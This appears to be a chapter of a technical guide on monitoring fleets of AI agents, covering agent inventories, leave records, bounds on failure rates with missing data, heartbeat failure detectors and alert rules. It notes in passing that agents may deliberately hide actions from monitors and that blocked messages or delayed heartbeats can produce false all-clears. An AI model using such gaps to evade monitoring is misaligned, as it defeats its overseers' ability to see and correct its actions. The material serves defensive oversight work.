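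A fixed expected count doesn't work with autoscaling, in which software adds and removes instances as the workload changes. If the fleet shrinks to 40 agents each night, a monitor that expects 200 will report 160 missing. The autoscaler should log each start and removal so that the inventory shows which agents should be running. The monitor has to compare identities as well as totals, because the total stays at 200 if five registered agents go silent while five unregistered ones start reporting.

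Restarts cause a different problem when the agent receives a new identity. The old identity looks missing, the new one looks like an extra agent, and the failure history is split between them. An agent that crashes and restarts every ten minutes could appear as six agents in an hour, five missing and the sixth with a clean record. To avoid this, the inventory can give each job a permanent identifier, such as "invoice agent 47", and number each start separately. At each restart, the supervising program closes the old entry and links it to the new one.

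### Agents that nobody registered

A register cannot reveal agents that nobody entered in it. Among respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance survey, unregistered agents most often came from internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and from AI platforms on which staff can build their own assistants (47%). *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that organisations require registration in their contracts with such platforms, so that an agent enters the register when an employee creates it.

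Operators can also compare the inventory with records kept for other reasons, such as lists of issued credentials, bills for model usage, and the payment tool's log. If the log shows a payment from an identity that isn't in the inventory, the operator has found an unregistered agent, even if that agent never sent any telemetry. This method finds only agents that appear in at least one of these records. The inventory's total is therefore a minimum, and any rate calculated from it is accurate only if no other agents exist.

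### Why joins and leaves must travel with the evidence

Even a well-kept inventory can be wrong if notice of an agent's departure arrives late or gets lost. Kekatos and colleagues prove that the monitor needs to receive joins and leaves on the same protected path as the events. The path is protected in the sense that it stores messages durably and numbers them, so the monitor can detect a missing one.

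Suppose the operator requires somebody to check each supplier's account for duplicate invoices every hour, and agent 60 is responsible for one supplier. Two different mornings could look the same to the monitor:

- The operator removes agent 60 at 10:55 and assigns nobody else to its supplier. Nobody checks the account between 11 a.m. and noon, so the fleet breaks the rule.
- Agent 60 stays in the fleet and checks the account at 11:20, but an attacker has blocked its messages since 10:55. The fleet follows the rule.

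On both mornings the monitor has reports from every agent except agent 60. It has to give the same verdict on the same evidence, so the only safe answer is "unknown", as in the earlier proof that a monitor must sometimes abstain. A perfect test of which agents can reach the monitor wouldn't help, because agent 60 can't reach it on either morning.

On the first morning, though, the monitor has every report of work done. Agent 60 had left and nobody took over, so the violation is already settled. The monitor has to withhold a verdict that the facts support, only because it has no record of the departure. Kekatos and colleagues prove this for rules about coverage, such as this one, and for rules with thresholds, such as a minimum share of agents that must comply. Checking either kind of rule requires knowing which agents belong to the fleet.

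A leave record on the protected path lets the monitor distinguish a skipped check from a lost report. If agent 60's leave record arrives with its last sequence number, and the monitor has every event up to that number, no report of a check can be missing. If none of those events is a check, the monitor can declare a violation. Without a leave record, the monitor treats agent 60 as a silent member and returns "unknown".

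Kekatos and colleagues measured the effect with their four-robot swarm, in which each robot watched one sector. In each mission, one robot either departed, leaving its sector unwatched, or kept watching but could not report. They ran six missions for each way of handling membership, testing each of these two events once at each of three times, and scored the monitor's verdict at regular intervals.

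| How the monitor handled a silent robot | False all-clears | Periods left unresolved although the departure had settled the answer | Periods decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed it had departed | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Assumed it was still a member | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Relied on join and leave records | 0 | 0 | 24 |

All 24 false all-clears came from missions in which the robot had departed. The monitor guessed correctly about the robot but still passed the mission, even though nobody was watching the robot's sector. An operator could make the same mistake by deleting both agent 60 and its supplier from the inventory. The supplier's account still needs checking after the agent leaves, so the inventory should list duties separately from agents.

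Assuming the robot was still a member avoided false all-clears but left 27 periods unresolved. Join and leave records eliminated both kinds of error, and the monitor still reported "unknown" when a robot had actually been silenced. The same pattern appeared with up to three departures per mission. The researchers simulated the message delivery and designed the test so that membership was the only possible source of error. The results show how the errors arise, but not how often they would occur in a working fleet.

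The benefit depends on the leave records arriving, because without one the monitor cannot distinguish an agent that left from one that was silenced. An agent that reconnects after an outage must also send the events it stored during the outage, so that the monitor can resolve the verdicts it had left unknown.

### Failure rates with agents missing

Leave records also make fleet-wide rates more precise. With 4 reported failures and ten silent agents, the invoice fleet's failure rate lies between 2% and 7%, as before. The range comes from combining the reporting agents with the silent ones:

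fleet rate = (190/200 × 4/190) + (10/200 × u) = 2% + (5% × u)

Here u is the unknown failure rate among the silent agents, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Statisticians call the ends of the resulting range worst-case bounds. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces the approach to the economist Charles Manski, who in 1989 set out what researchers can conclude from incomplete data without assuming anything about the missing part. For a rate, the width of the range equals the share of data missing, so if 5% of the agents are silent, the range is 5 percentage points wide.

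If the four finished agents filed leave records before noon, the operator can remove them from the noon population. That leaves 196 agents, six of them silent.

| What the operator counts | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agents that reported | 4/190 (2.1%) | No range shown |
| All 200, with 10 unaccounted for | 4/200 (2.0%) | 14/200 (7.0%) |
| The 196 still in the fleet, with 6 unaccounted for | 4/196 (2.0%) | 10/196 (5.1%) |
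| All 200, if the leave records also show that the 4 finished agents succeeded | 4/200 (2.0%) | 10/200 (5.0%) |

The figure of 2.1% is correct for the agents that reported, but presenting it as the fleet's rate hides the range of possible rates. The last two rows show why the operator should define the population in advance. For the 196 agents, the rate could be as high as 5.1%, so it is unclear whether an alert set to fire above 5% should fire. For all 200, the highest possible rate is exactly 5%, so the alert stays off. Both populations are reasonable, but an operator who chooses between them after seeing the numbers can choose whether the alert stays off.

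Worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful. If 100 of the 200 agents were silent, the range would be 50 percentage points wide. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used such bounds in 1953 for surveys with missing answers, then abandoned them because they were so conservative. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that no valid range can be narrower than the worst-case one without further information or assumptions.

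The further information can be the reason data are missing. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applied this to a study of HIV in Malawi, where some people's test results were missing because of careless data collection or because they had moved away. The researchers assumed these reasons were unrelated to whether a person had HIV, which let them narrow the range. The more results were missing for unrelated reasons, the narrower the range became.

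The same reasoning could apply to the two invoice agents that lost their connection. Suppose a network log shows that a switch failed, and the operator is confident that the failure was unrelated to the agents' tasks. The operator can then assume that these two fail about as often as the rest and leave them out, which gives a range of 4/194 to 8/194, or 2.1% to 4.1%. This range estimates how often such agents fail, not how many failed that morning, since both disconnected agents may have failed. The estimate would be wrong if the agents' own activity had overloaded the switch.

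### When failure causes the silence

The reason an agent goes silent often depends on how its task went. In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin set out the conditions under which researchers can ignore the process that caused data to go missing. Roughly, they can ignore it if the chance of a value being missing doesn't depend on the value itself, once they have accounted for the data they do have. A crash violates this condition because it can ruin the task and also prevent the report.

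Three of the silent invoice agents crashed. If a supervising program recorded that they crashed mid-task, the fleet has at least 7 failures among 196 agents, or 3.6%, compared with 2.1% among the agents that reported. Similarly, *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that when agents deliberately hide their actions from a monitor that only observes, the records contain too few incidents and the estimated rates are too low.

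Removing agents from the inventory can also lower the failure rate even when no agent has improved. Suppose all ten silent agents had failed, so that the true rate was 14 in 200, or 7%. If the operator deletes those ten, the rate falls to 4 in 190, or 2.1%. This could happen by accident if an autoscaler replaces unhealthy instances with new ones that have no failures on record. It could also be deliberate. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that people could use a cheap failure detector to find failing runs and quietly drop them instead of escalating them.

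To prevent this, the operator can calculate the failure rate over every agent that ran during the period, including those since removed, and keep each agent's last known result in its leave record. Someone other than the person responsible for that rate should be able to review the removals.

Collections of published incidents have the same weakness. Wu acknowledges that his study of silent failures includes only those that eventually came to light, so it can't show how long the longest ones last. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent failures, has no count of the systems or runs in which incidents could have occurred, and therefore warns against using its totals to estimate how common failures are. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests applying Manski's bounds to incident databases. The resulting ranges widen as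 the share of unreported incidents grows.

### When the monitor has found no violations

If all 190 reporting agents followed the payment rule, the observed violation rate is zero, but the underlying rate may be higher. Suppose each agent independently breaks the rule with probability p. The chance of seeing no violations among n agents is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n.

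Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After zero violations in n observations, the 95% confidence interval for the true violation rate runs from 0 to 3/n. The approximation works well when n is above 30. For 190 agents, the upper limit is 3/190, or 1.6%. At 99% confidence, about 4.6 replaces the 3, and the limit rises to 2.4%.

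If the rule concerns payments and the 190 agents made only 12 between them, n is 12, not 190. That is too few for the approximation, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 22%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how many patients a study observed, for how long, and how thoroughly it looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. For a fleet, the last question includes whether the monitor would have recognised a violation it saw.

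The rule of three also assumes that the agents are independent, which is doubtful for a fleet running the same model. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* notes that a shared model or environment can make agents behave alike even if they never communicate. Suppose each agent has a 2% chance of breaking the rule. If the agents are independent, all 190 will comply only about 2% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. But if they always behave identically, all 190 will comply 98% of the time, and a clean result provides no more evidence than a single compliant agent would.

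Applying the 1.6% limit to the silent agents also requires assuming that they resemble the reporting ones. To avoid that assumption, the operator can keep the 1.6% limit for the reporting agents, which make up 95% of the fleet, and use a limit of 100% for the silent 5%. The weighted average gives a limit of about 6.5% for the whole fleet. Most of it comes from the ten silent agents, so accounting for them would help more than collecting further clean reports from the other 190.

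If the monitor has no observations, the probability of recording no violations is (1 − p)⁰ = 1 for any violation rate p. An empty log is therefore as compatible with a violation rate of 100% as with a rate of zero. A screen that shows "0 violations" should also show the number of observations, so that readers can distinguish no violations in 190 observations from no observations.

### Measuring how much activity is monitored

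Coverage can also measure the share of activity monitored instead of the share of agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. In October, CNA reported METR's estimate that 75% to 94% of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model was eligible for monitoring. Even if monitors had examined all the eligible traffic and found no violations, they would not have examined the remaining 6% to 25%.

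The review covered the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's own account, stated that OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

To calculate the unmonitored share of traffic, an operator needs to measure total traffic independently of the monitor. One way is to count calls at the servers that run the model, because agents have to call them whether or not anyone is monitoring the traffic. The operator can then match those calls to the inventory to find which agents account for the unmonitored share.

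## Detecting missing events and silent agents

With an inventory, the monitor can check each of the 200 invoice agents for missing reports. A single event may be missing from a stream that otherwise continues, or the whole stream may stop. The monitor can prove that an event is missing by counting, but it can judge whether a stream has stopped only by the time since the last message.

### Gaps in sequence numbers

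If each agent numbers its events 1, 2, 3 and so on, the monitor can detect missing events by checking for gaps. For example, if it has events 410 and 412 from agent 47 but not 411, agent 47 must have produced event 411 before 412. Kekatos and colleagues prove that this check never raises a false alarm, as long as agents don't skip numbers and nobody forges events. The check also needs little memory. If messages arrive in order, the monitor stores only the highest number received from each agent. If they can arrive out of order, it also stores the numbers that came early.

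A gap shows that an event is missing, but the event may still arrive. Until it does, the monitor should report "unknown" for any rule whose result the missing event could change.

If sampling discards events after the agent has numbered them, it leaves gaps that look like losses. Events discarded before numbering leave no trace, and one of them could be a payment. An operator who samples to save money can exempt payments and approvals from sampling and number them in a separate sequence. The counter may also begin again at 1 when an agent restarts. The start number in the inventory distinguishes event 1 of agent 47's fourth start from event 1 of its third.

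A gap doesn't show what the missing event was. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) describes a way to rank the possibilities. In the paper's example, a Mars rover expects a control message every 30 minutes. While the rover is acting autonomously, 90% of these messages are routine pings, and the rest are orders to stop or change speed. If a message fails to arrive, the rover's software keeps every possible state, weighted by its probability, and later messages may rule some out.

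If 2% of agent 47's events are payments, the missing event 411 has about a 2% chance of being one. Staff could use such estimates to decide which gaps to investigate first. The estimates don't justify a pass, and they are worthless if somebody chose which event to suppress.

### Completeness and accuracy

If agent 47 sends nothing after event 412, no gap appears. The monitor then needs a failure detector, a component that decides which processes to suspect of having crashed, usually because their heartbeats are late. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, describe these detectors by two properties:

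- Completeness: the detector eventually suspects every crashed process, and goes on suspecting it.
- Accuracy: the detector does not suspect processes that are still running.

Completeness and accuracy are each easy to achieve alone. A detector that always suspects every process is complete, and one that never suspects any process is accurate. Chandra and Toueg call a detector perfect if it eventually suspects every crashed process and never suspects a process before it crashes.

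If message delays have no upper limit, no timeout can detect every crashed agent without sometimes suspecting a running one. Suppose the monitor waits 90 seconds before suspecting an agent. It can't distinguish a crashed agent from a running one whose heartbeat takes 91 seconds to arrive. A ten-minute timeout has the same problem, because a heartbeat could take eleven minutes.

Chandra and Toueg therefore allow the detector to make mistakes and correct them. If a heartbeat arrives from a suspected process, the detector removes the suspicion and lengthens its timeout for that process. In many real systems, the timeout eventually exceeds the delays and the mistakes stop. Such a detector is called "eventually perfect", although its output doesn't show when the mistakes have stopped. A detector that never shortens its timeouts also takes longer to detect real crashes as the timeouts grow. Anyone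 who can delay heartbeats could lengthen the timeouts on purpose, so an operator should set a maximum.

Even a perfect crash detector would not be enough for the invoice fleet, because an agent with a blocked connection is alive and can still release payments, as Kekatos and colleagues point out for their own systems. The monitor needs to determine whether it is missing events that an agent has produced. When a timeout expires, the monitor should mark the agent's evidence as unavailable and leave open whether the agent has crashed.

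The swarm experiment confirmed that gap checks and timeouts catch different failures. Without gap checks, the monitor gave one false all-clear when a report went missing but none when a robot was jammed. Without timeouts, it gave two false all-clears when a robot was jammed but none when a report went missing.

### Choosing a timeout for 200 agents

Suppose each invoice agent sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds, and the network loses 1% of heartbeats, each independently of the others. One agent sends 2,880 heartbeats a day, and the fleet sends 576,000. If the monitor suspects an agent after k consecutive missed heartbeats, the expected number of false suspicions per day is approximately:

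576,000 × 0.01ᵏ

| Missed heartbeats before suspicion | False suspicions per day | Detection time after a crash, plus network delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,760 | 0 to 30 seconds |
| 2 | 58 | 30 to 60 seconds |
| 3 | 0.6 | 60 to 90 seconds |
| 4 | 0.006 | 90 to 120 seconds |

Detection time varies because an agent can crash at any point between two heartbeats. With a limit of three missed heartbeats, an agent that crashes just after sending a heartbeat misses those due 30, 60 and 90 seconds later, so detection takes 90 seconds. If it crashes just before a heartbeat is due, detection takes 60 seconds.

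Waiting for a third missed heartbeat eliminates 99% of the false suspicions but delays detection by 30 seconds. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what a suspicion triggers. Isis, an early toolkit for fault-tolerant systems, forced any wrongly suspected process to crash, which made every suspicion correct. An operator who copied this approach with a limit of two missed heartbeats would kill about 58 healthy invoice agents a day.

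If message losses were independent, the operator could reduce both false suspicions and detection time by sending heartbeats more often. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a limit of four missed heartbeats, the formula gives one false suspicion in 58 days and detection within 30 to 40 seconds, for three times as many messages. Real networks, however, tend to lose messages in bursts.

### When losses come in bursts

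For *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (2004), Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues sent about ten heartbeats per second from Switzerland to Japan for a week. The network lost about 0.4% of the nearly 6 million heartbeats, in only 814 bursts averaging about 28 heartbeats each. The longest burst lasted about two minutes and removed 1,093 heartbeats in a row.

At that loss rate, the independence formula predicts that an agent sending a heartbeat every 30 seconds would lose three in a row about once in 15 years. But the two-minute burst would have removed at least three heartbeats, causing a false suspicion in the week of the test.

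Bursts can also affect many agents at once. If 50 invoice agents share a failing switch, the monitor will suspect all 50 within about half a minute of each other. An average of 0.6 false suspicions a day could mean none for months and then 50 in one morning.

Sending heartbeats more often does little to prevent these mistakes, because the length of silence the monitor allows matters more than the number of heartbeats missed. With a limit of four missed heartbeats at 10-second intervals, the monitor would suspect a failure after about 40 seconds, so a one-minute outage would trigger a suspicion. With a limit of three at 30-second intervals, it would wait about 90 seconds, and the same outage would pass unnoticed.

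*Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini, 2026) compared 13 failure detectors on a network of four machines in Sweden, Poland and Belgium. When a detector had to respond within 100 milliseconds, sending heartbeats every 10 milliseconds instead of every 100 cut the lowest achievable rate of false suspicions by 99%. When it had 500 milliseconds, the less frequent heartbeats did slightly better. These time limits are far shorter than an agent fleet needs, but the result suggests that more frequent heartbeats help little once the timeout spans several heartbeat intervals.

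One 24-hour recording contained a gap of 219.7 seconds. To avoid a false suspicion during a gap that long, the invoice monitor would have to wait for nine missed heartbeats, and it would then take four minutes or more to detect a real crash. An operator may prefer to accept an occasional false suspicion and correct it quickly.

### Measuring a detector's mistakes

Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, measure a detector by three quantities:

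- Detection time: how long after a crash the detector begins to suspect the process permanently.
- Mistake recurrence time: how long it is from the start of one false suspicion to the start of the next.
- Mistake duration: how long a false suspicion lasts.

The share of time in which a detector is wrong about a running process equals the average mistake duration divided by the average recurrence time. That share alone can be misleading because it doesn't show how often mistakes occur. A detector that makes one four-minute mistake every 16 minutes is wrong 25% of the time, and so is one that makes a one-minute mistake every four minutes, but the second interrupts staff four times as often. The mistake rate alone can also be misleading, as the 219.7-second gap shows. The gap caused only one false suspicion, which barely affected the mistake rate, but it accounted for most of the time that the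 best detectors were wrong.

For the invoice fleet, with a limit of three and independent losses, the average recurrence time is about 347 days per agent, and each mistake lasts about 30 seconds on average, until the next heartbeat arrives. Across 200 agents, that is a false suspicion every day or two. The operator should therefore set the target for the whole fleet rather than for each agent. A target of one mistake per agent per month would allow six or seven a day across the fleet.

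Chen and colleagues also improved the timeout. A simple detector restarts its timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. An unusually fast heartbeat therefore starts the timer early, so it is more likely to expire before the next heartbeat arrives and cause a false suspicion. If the last heartbeat before a crash is slow, the timer starts late and delays detection.

Their detector instead checks at fixed times, called freshness points, each a set delay after a heartbeat is scheduled to be sent. At that point, the detector trusts the process if it has received that heartbeat or a later one, and otherwise suspects it until one arrives. It therefore detects a crash within the heartbeat interval plus the set delay, however slow the network is. Chen and colleagues prove that no detector with the same heartbeat rate and the same limit on detection time is right a larger share of the time.

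In their worked example, an application needs to detect crashes within 30 seconds and, on average, make at most one mistake a month and correct mistakes within a minute. The network loses 1% of messages, and the average delay is 0.02 seconds. The calculation gives a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds and a freshness point 20.03 seconds after each. The interval is slightly below 10 seconds so that a third heartbeat can arrive before the first one's freshness point. The third is sent 19.94 seconds after the first, which leaves it 0.09 seconds to arrive, so the detector makes a mistake only if three in a row are lost or late.

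This calculation also assumes that losses are independent. The version described here needs synchronised clocks, but Chen gives another that does not. If network conditions change during the day, the detector can re-estimate the loss rate and delays from recent heartbeats and recalculate both settings.

### Timeouts that adapt to the network

The phi-accrual detector of Hayashibara and colleagues replaces the choice between "trust" and "suspect" with a suspicion level, φ, that rises as a heartbeat becomes later. The detector records recent intervals between heartbeats, 1,000 of them in most of the tests, and fits a normal distribution to them. It then calculates:

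φ = −log₁₀(P)

P is the probability, under that distribution, that a heartbeat will arrive later than the current moment. Suspecting the process would be a mistake about 10% of the time at φ = 1, 1% at φ = 2, and 0.1% at φ = 3.

If an invoice agent's heartbeats arrive every 30 seconds with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, φ reaches 3 about 36 seconds after the last one. If the network becomes erratic and the standard deviation rises to 10 seconds, φ takes about 61 seconds to reach 3, so the same threshold gives a longer timeout.

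The stated probabilities understate the risk of false suspicion when the network loses heartbeats. One lost heartbeat creates a 60-second interval, which a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 seconds treats as practically impossible. In the test between Switzerland and Japan, single losses stopped causing false suspicions only at thresholds between 8 and 12, even though a threshold of 8 nominally means one mistake in 100 million. Operators should set the threshold by testing it on their own network's records.

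A continuous scale also lets one detector support several responses. Hayashibara and colleagues give the example of a program that distributes jobs to workers. At a low value of φ, the program stops sending new jobs to the worker. At a moderate value, it gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others, and at a high value it removes the worker from its list. In the invoice fleet, the middle step could cause a duplicate payment if the suspected agent is still running. The method is available in current software, including Apache Pekko's *PhiAccrualFailureDetector*, where the operator sets the threshold.

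The monitor may also be slow. If it is overloaded and processes heartbeats two minutes late, it could suspect all 200 healthy agents of having failed. *Lifeguard* (2017) addresses this problem in systems whose members watch one another. A member that suspects another starts with a long timeout and shortens it each time it processes an independent suspicion of the same member. A member that has fallen behind on its messages processes those suspicions late, so its timeout stays long. An operator with several monitors could likewise require a second monitor to agree before shortening the wait.

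Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini compared detectors and found that none was best under all conditions. They recommend first fixing the longest acceptable detection time, then choosing the detector and settings that make the fewest mistakes within it. With a limit of 500 milliseconds, a detector called 2W was the best choice in 12 of 16 cases. It keeps a short history of delays to react to sudden changes and a long one to retain information from stable periods.

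### Heartbeats during long model calls

An AI agent spends much of its time waiting for a language model to respond, and a single call can last several minutes. It therefore matters which part of the agent sends the heartbeat.

A heartbeat sent by the work loop shows that the agent is getting through its steps. But the loop sends no heartbeats while it waits for the model, so with a 90-second timeout, a healthy agent would look silent during every five-minute call. A heartbeat sent by a separate thread continues during the call, but it also continues if the loop has hung, so it shows only that the process is running.

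The operator can combine the two by having the separate thread send heartbeats that include the time of the work loop's last progress. The loop updates this time whenever it finishes a step. Before a long operation, it also records what it is about to do and when the operation should be finished. The monitor then applies two limits:

- If three heartbeats fail to arrive, the monitor marks the agent's evidence as unavailable.
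- If heartbeats arrive but the current operation has passed its time limit, the monitor reports that the agent may be stuck.

Time limits should differ by operation, since ten minutes may be normal for a model call but far too long for a database lookup. Many operators already have the data to set these limits. Wang and colleagues' survey of agent logs lists latency and timestamps among the runtime information that logging tools can record. If the model returns its response in pieces, the agent can count each piece as progress and use a shorter limit.

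An agent can make progress in this sense without doing useful work. One that repeats the same failed search every ten seconds would pass both checks. Detecting this requires rules about what the agent is doing, and those rules work only if its events reach the monitor.

### What each heartbeat should carry

Gap checks cannot detect the loss of the last events in a stream. Suppose agent 47 sends events 1 to 412, then releases a payment and reports it as event 413, but the network loses that event. If the agent has nothing more to report, no event 414 arrives to reveal the gap. The monitor has an unbroken sequence from 1 to 412, just as it would if the agent had never released the payment.

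Ordinary heartbeats show only that the agent is running, so they don't reveal that its most recent event was lost. But if the monitor has received every event up to 412 and the next heartbeat includes 413 as the agent's highest sequence number, the monitor can tell that one event is missing. If that heartbeat is lost too, the following one carries the same or a higher number, and if none arrive, the timeout expires. For an agent that has finished, the monitor can make the same check using the last sequence number in its leave record.

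Each heartbeat could therefore contain the following:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Instance and start number | Invoice agent 47, third start | Matches the heartbeat to the inventory |
| Heartbeat number | 1,204 | Measures how many heartbeats the network loses |
| Time sent | 11:59:30 | Shows how far the agent's record extends |
| Highest event number | 413 | Exposes missing events, including the last one |
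| Last progress | 11:57:10 | Helps distinguish a working agent from a hung one |
| Current operation and time limit | Model call, due by 12:02 | Prevents false alarms during long calls |
| Events not yet delivered | 3 | Gives early warning of a delivery problem |

An operator might drop the heartbeats and keep the events to reduce traffic. Kekatos and colleagues tested this in the same experiment that halved the swarm's event reports. They assumed 96 bytes for each event and 24 bytes for each summary message, which served as a heartbeat and carried the highest sequence number. Each robot produced four events per period.

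| What each robot sent | Bytes per robot per period | False all-clears | Unknown verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events and the summary | 364 | 0 of 69 | 26 of 69 |
| All events, no summary | 340 | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Summary only | 24 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |

Dropping the summary reduced traffic by less than 7% and produced 25 false all-clears in 72 scored periods. In the run with a lost report, that report was the robot's last event, so no later event exposed the gap. In the run with a jammed robot, the monitor expected no heartbeat, so it could not detect that one was missing. When only the summary was sent, the monitor gave no false all-clears but also detected no violations, the same result as when the reports were halved.

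The summary stays the same size however busy the robots are. When the researchers raised the rate from 1 to 16 events per period, the summary's share of the traffic fell from 19% to less than 2%. The byte counts are assumptions, not measurements, but heartbeats would add little traffic for the invoice fleet too. At 24 bytes each, its 576,000 daily heartbeats would total about 14 megabytes. At 200 bytes each, enough for the additional fields, they would total about 115 megabytes.

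Agents have to send some kind of message regularly. Kekatos and colleagues prove that if an agent sends nothing during a period, no sound monitor can confirm that the agent followed a rule it could have broken unseen in that period. An operator can make the periods longer, but the monitor will then take longer to confirm that agents complied.

### Dating the verdict

A timeout leaves an interval in which an agent has gone silent but the monitor has not yet flagged it. Suppose agent 47 sends a heartbeat at 11:58:40 and then loses its connection. At 11:59 it pays an invoice that another agent has already paid. By noon it has missed only two heartbeats and the limit is three, so the monitor still treats its record as current. A verdict of "no violation as of noon" would be wrong because the monitor has no record of the duplicate payment.

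A shorter timeout narrows this interval but cannot remove it. Kekatos and colleagues instead date each verdict to the latest time up to which the monitor has a complete record from every agent. An agent's record is complete up to its latest heartbeat if the monitor holds every event up to the number in that heartbeat. The verdict takes the earliest of these times across the fleet. In the example, the monitor would correctly report at noon that it had found no violation up to 11:58:40.

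If agent 47 stays silent, the date on its verdict stays at 11:58:40. The verdict remains true for that moment but becomes less useful over time, and when the timeout expires, the monitor reports "unknown" for the time after 11:58:40. Readers need to see the date next to the verdict, because a pass from 20 minutes ago doesn't cover the last 20 minutes.

Normally the delay is at most one heartbeat interval plus the network delay. In a large fleet it is often longer, because the slowest agent determines the fleet's date. With 200 agents and 1% loss, the chance that every heartbeat in a given round arrives is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so most rounds lose at least one. Each such round holds the date back by up to another 30 seconds. The agent's next heartbeat makes up for the lost one, because its event number covers everything before it.

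A single date for the whole fleet also lets one disconnected agent delay the verdict on the other 199. The monitor can avoid this by showing a date for each agent or team alongside the fleet date. It excludes agents with leave records from the calculation once it has all their events, so the four invoice agents that finished need not keep the date from advancing.

The monitor also has to measure timeouts with its own clock. Some stream-processing programs advance their clock only when a new message arrives, using the message's timestamp. If all 200 agents lost their connection at once, no messages would arrive, the clock would stop, and no timeout would expire. A heartbeat service running on the same machines as the agents has a similar weakness, because the same fault may cut off both the agents and the service.

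### When a collector fails

Suppose a collector serving 50 invoice agents fails before forwarding 30 events it has received. The agents switch to another collector and continue. The monitor's ability to detect the loss depends on whether the agents or the collector numbered the events.

If a collector fails before forwarding 30 events and is replaced, the monitor's ability to detect the loss depends on where the events were numbered. If the collector numbered them, the missing numbers were lost with it, and the monitor receives one unbroken sequence from the old collector and another from its replacement. If each agent numbers its own events, the monitor detects the gap when an affected agent's next event or heartbeat arrives, but not before.

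Kekatos and colleagues simulated this with their swarm by destroying a collector at six points during the mission. In the results below, each robot deleted an event once the collector acknowledged it.

| Who numbered the events | How the monitor dated its verdicts | Runs with a false all-clear | Periods in which the loss went undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collector | Current time | 6 of 6 | 22 |
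| Each robot | Current time | 6 of 6 | 7 |
| Each robot | Last complete moment | 0 of 6 | 0 |

With the collector's numbering, the loss stayed hidden for the rest of the mission. When the robots did the numbering, false all-clears continued until the affected robot's next report, although the researchers had at first believed this numbering would be enough. Dating each verdict to the last complete moment eliminated the false all-clears, but verdicts ran an average of 4.3 periods behind. When the researchers repeated the test with real messaging software and killed the collector's process, the dating rule again prevented every false all-clear. Without it, false all-clears appeared in four to six of the six runs, depending on the configuration.

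In all three configurations in the table, the robots had already deleted the lost events, so detecting the loss could not recover them and the monitor could never reach a definite verdict. When robots kept each event until the monitor itself had acknowledged it, they could resend the lost events through the new collector, and the monitor reached a definite verdict in all six runs. Until those events arrive, the new collector should mark the period since the old one's last confirmed delivery as incomplete.

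Resending events can create duplicates, because the monitor may have received an event whose acknowledgement was lost. Each event needs a permanent identifier so that the monitor does not count one $300 payment as two. Agents also need enough storage to hold their unsent events during an outage. An invoice agent that produces four 96-byte events every 30 seconds would need about 1.1 megabytes for a full day, although saving complete prompts and responses would take much more.

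If the storage fills up, software can either silently delete the oldest events or refuse new ones and report an error. Kekatos and colleagues recommend refusing, because silent deletion destroys the information that the monitor needs to detect the loss. The operator has to decide in advance whether an agent may keep working after its storage refuses an event, since it would be acting without a record. Resending also cannot help if the agent's machine is destroyed along with its stored events. The operator then has to look for the missing payments in records kept by others, such as the bank.

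## Writing alert rules for missing data

Most alert rules compare a measurement with a limit, and several widely used tools handle missing measurements badly by default. For example, if an agent crashes while its measurement is over the limit, one of these tools may close the alert and report the problem as resolved.

### How a crash can resolve an alert

Suppose the operator monitors the invoice fleet with Prometheus. Prometheus contacts each agent once a minute to collect measurements, which is known as scraping, and stores each agent's values as a separate time series. It also evaluates its alert rules once a minute. One rule fires when an agent's failure rate stays above 20% for five minutes.

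1. At 11:40, agent 47's failure rate rises to 30%, and the alert becomes pending.
2. At 11:45, the rate is still 30%, so the alert fires and pages an engineer.
3. At 11:51, Prometheus scrapes the agent successfully for the last time. The agent then crashes.
4. At 11:52, the scrape fails. Prometheus marks every series from the agent's previous scrape as stale, as Robust Perception's *How should a monitoring system deal with metrics no longer being there?* explains.
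5. The rule runs again. According to Prometheus' *Querying basics*, a query returns no value for a stale series, so the comparison with 20% returns nothing for agent 47.
6. The alert deactivates, and the engineer receives a message that the problem is resolved.

A contributor to *what to do about flapping alerts?*, a discussion among Prometheus users, says this false recovery comes from the design of alert rules, in which an empty result means "no alert" but can also mean "no data".

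林浩 (2020), in *missing data point make alert resolved*, described a real case in which a rule paged staff when a server had more than 500 processes stuck in an uninterruptible wait. The program that reported this number ran on the same server and had trouble running when the server did. Data points went missing, and each gap resolved the alert. An agent that reports its own failure rate has the same weakness.

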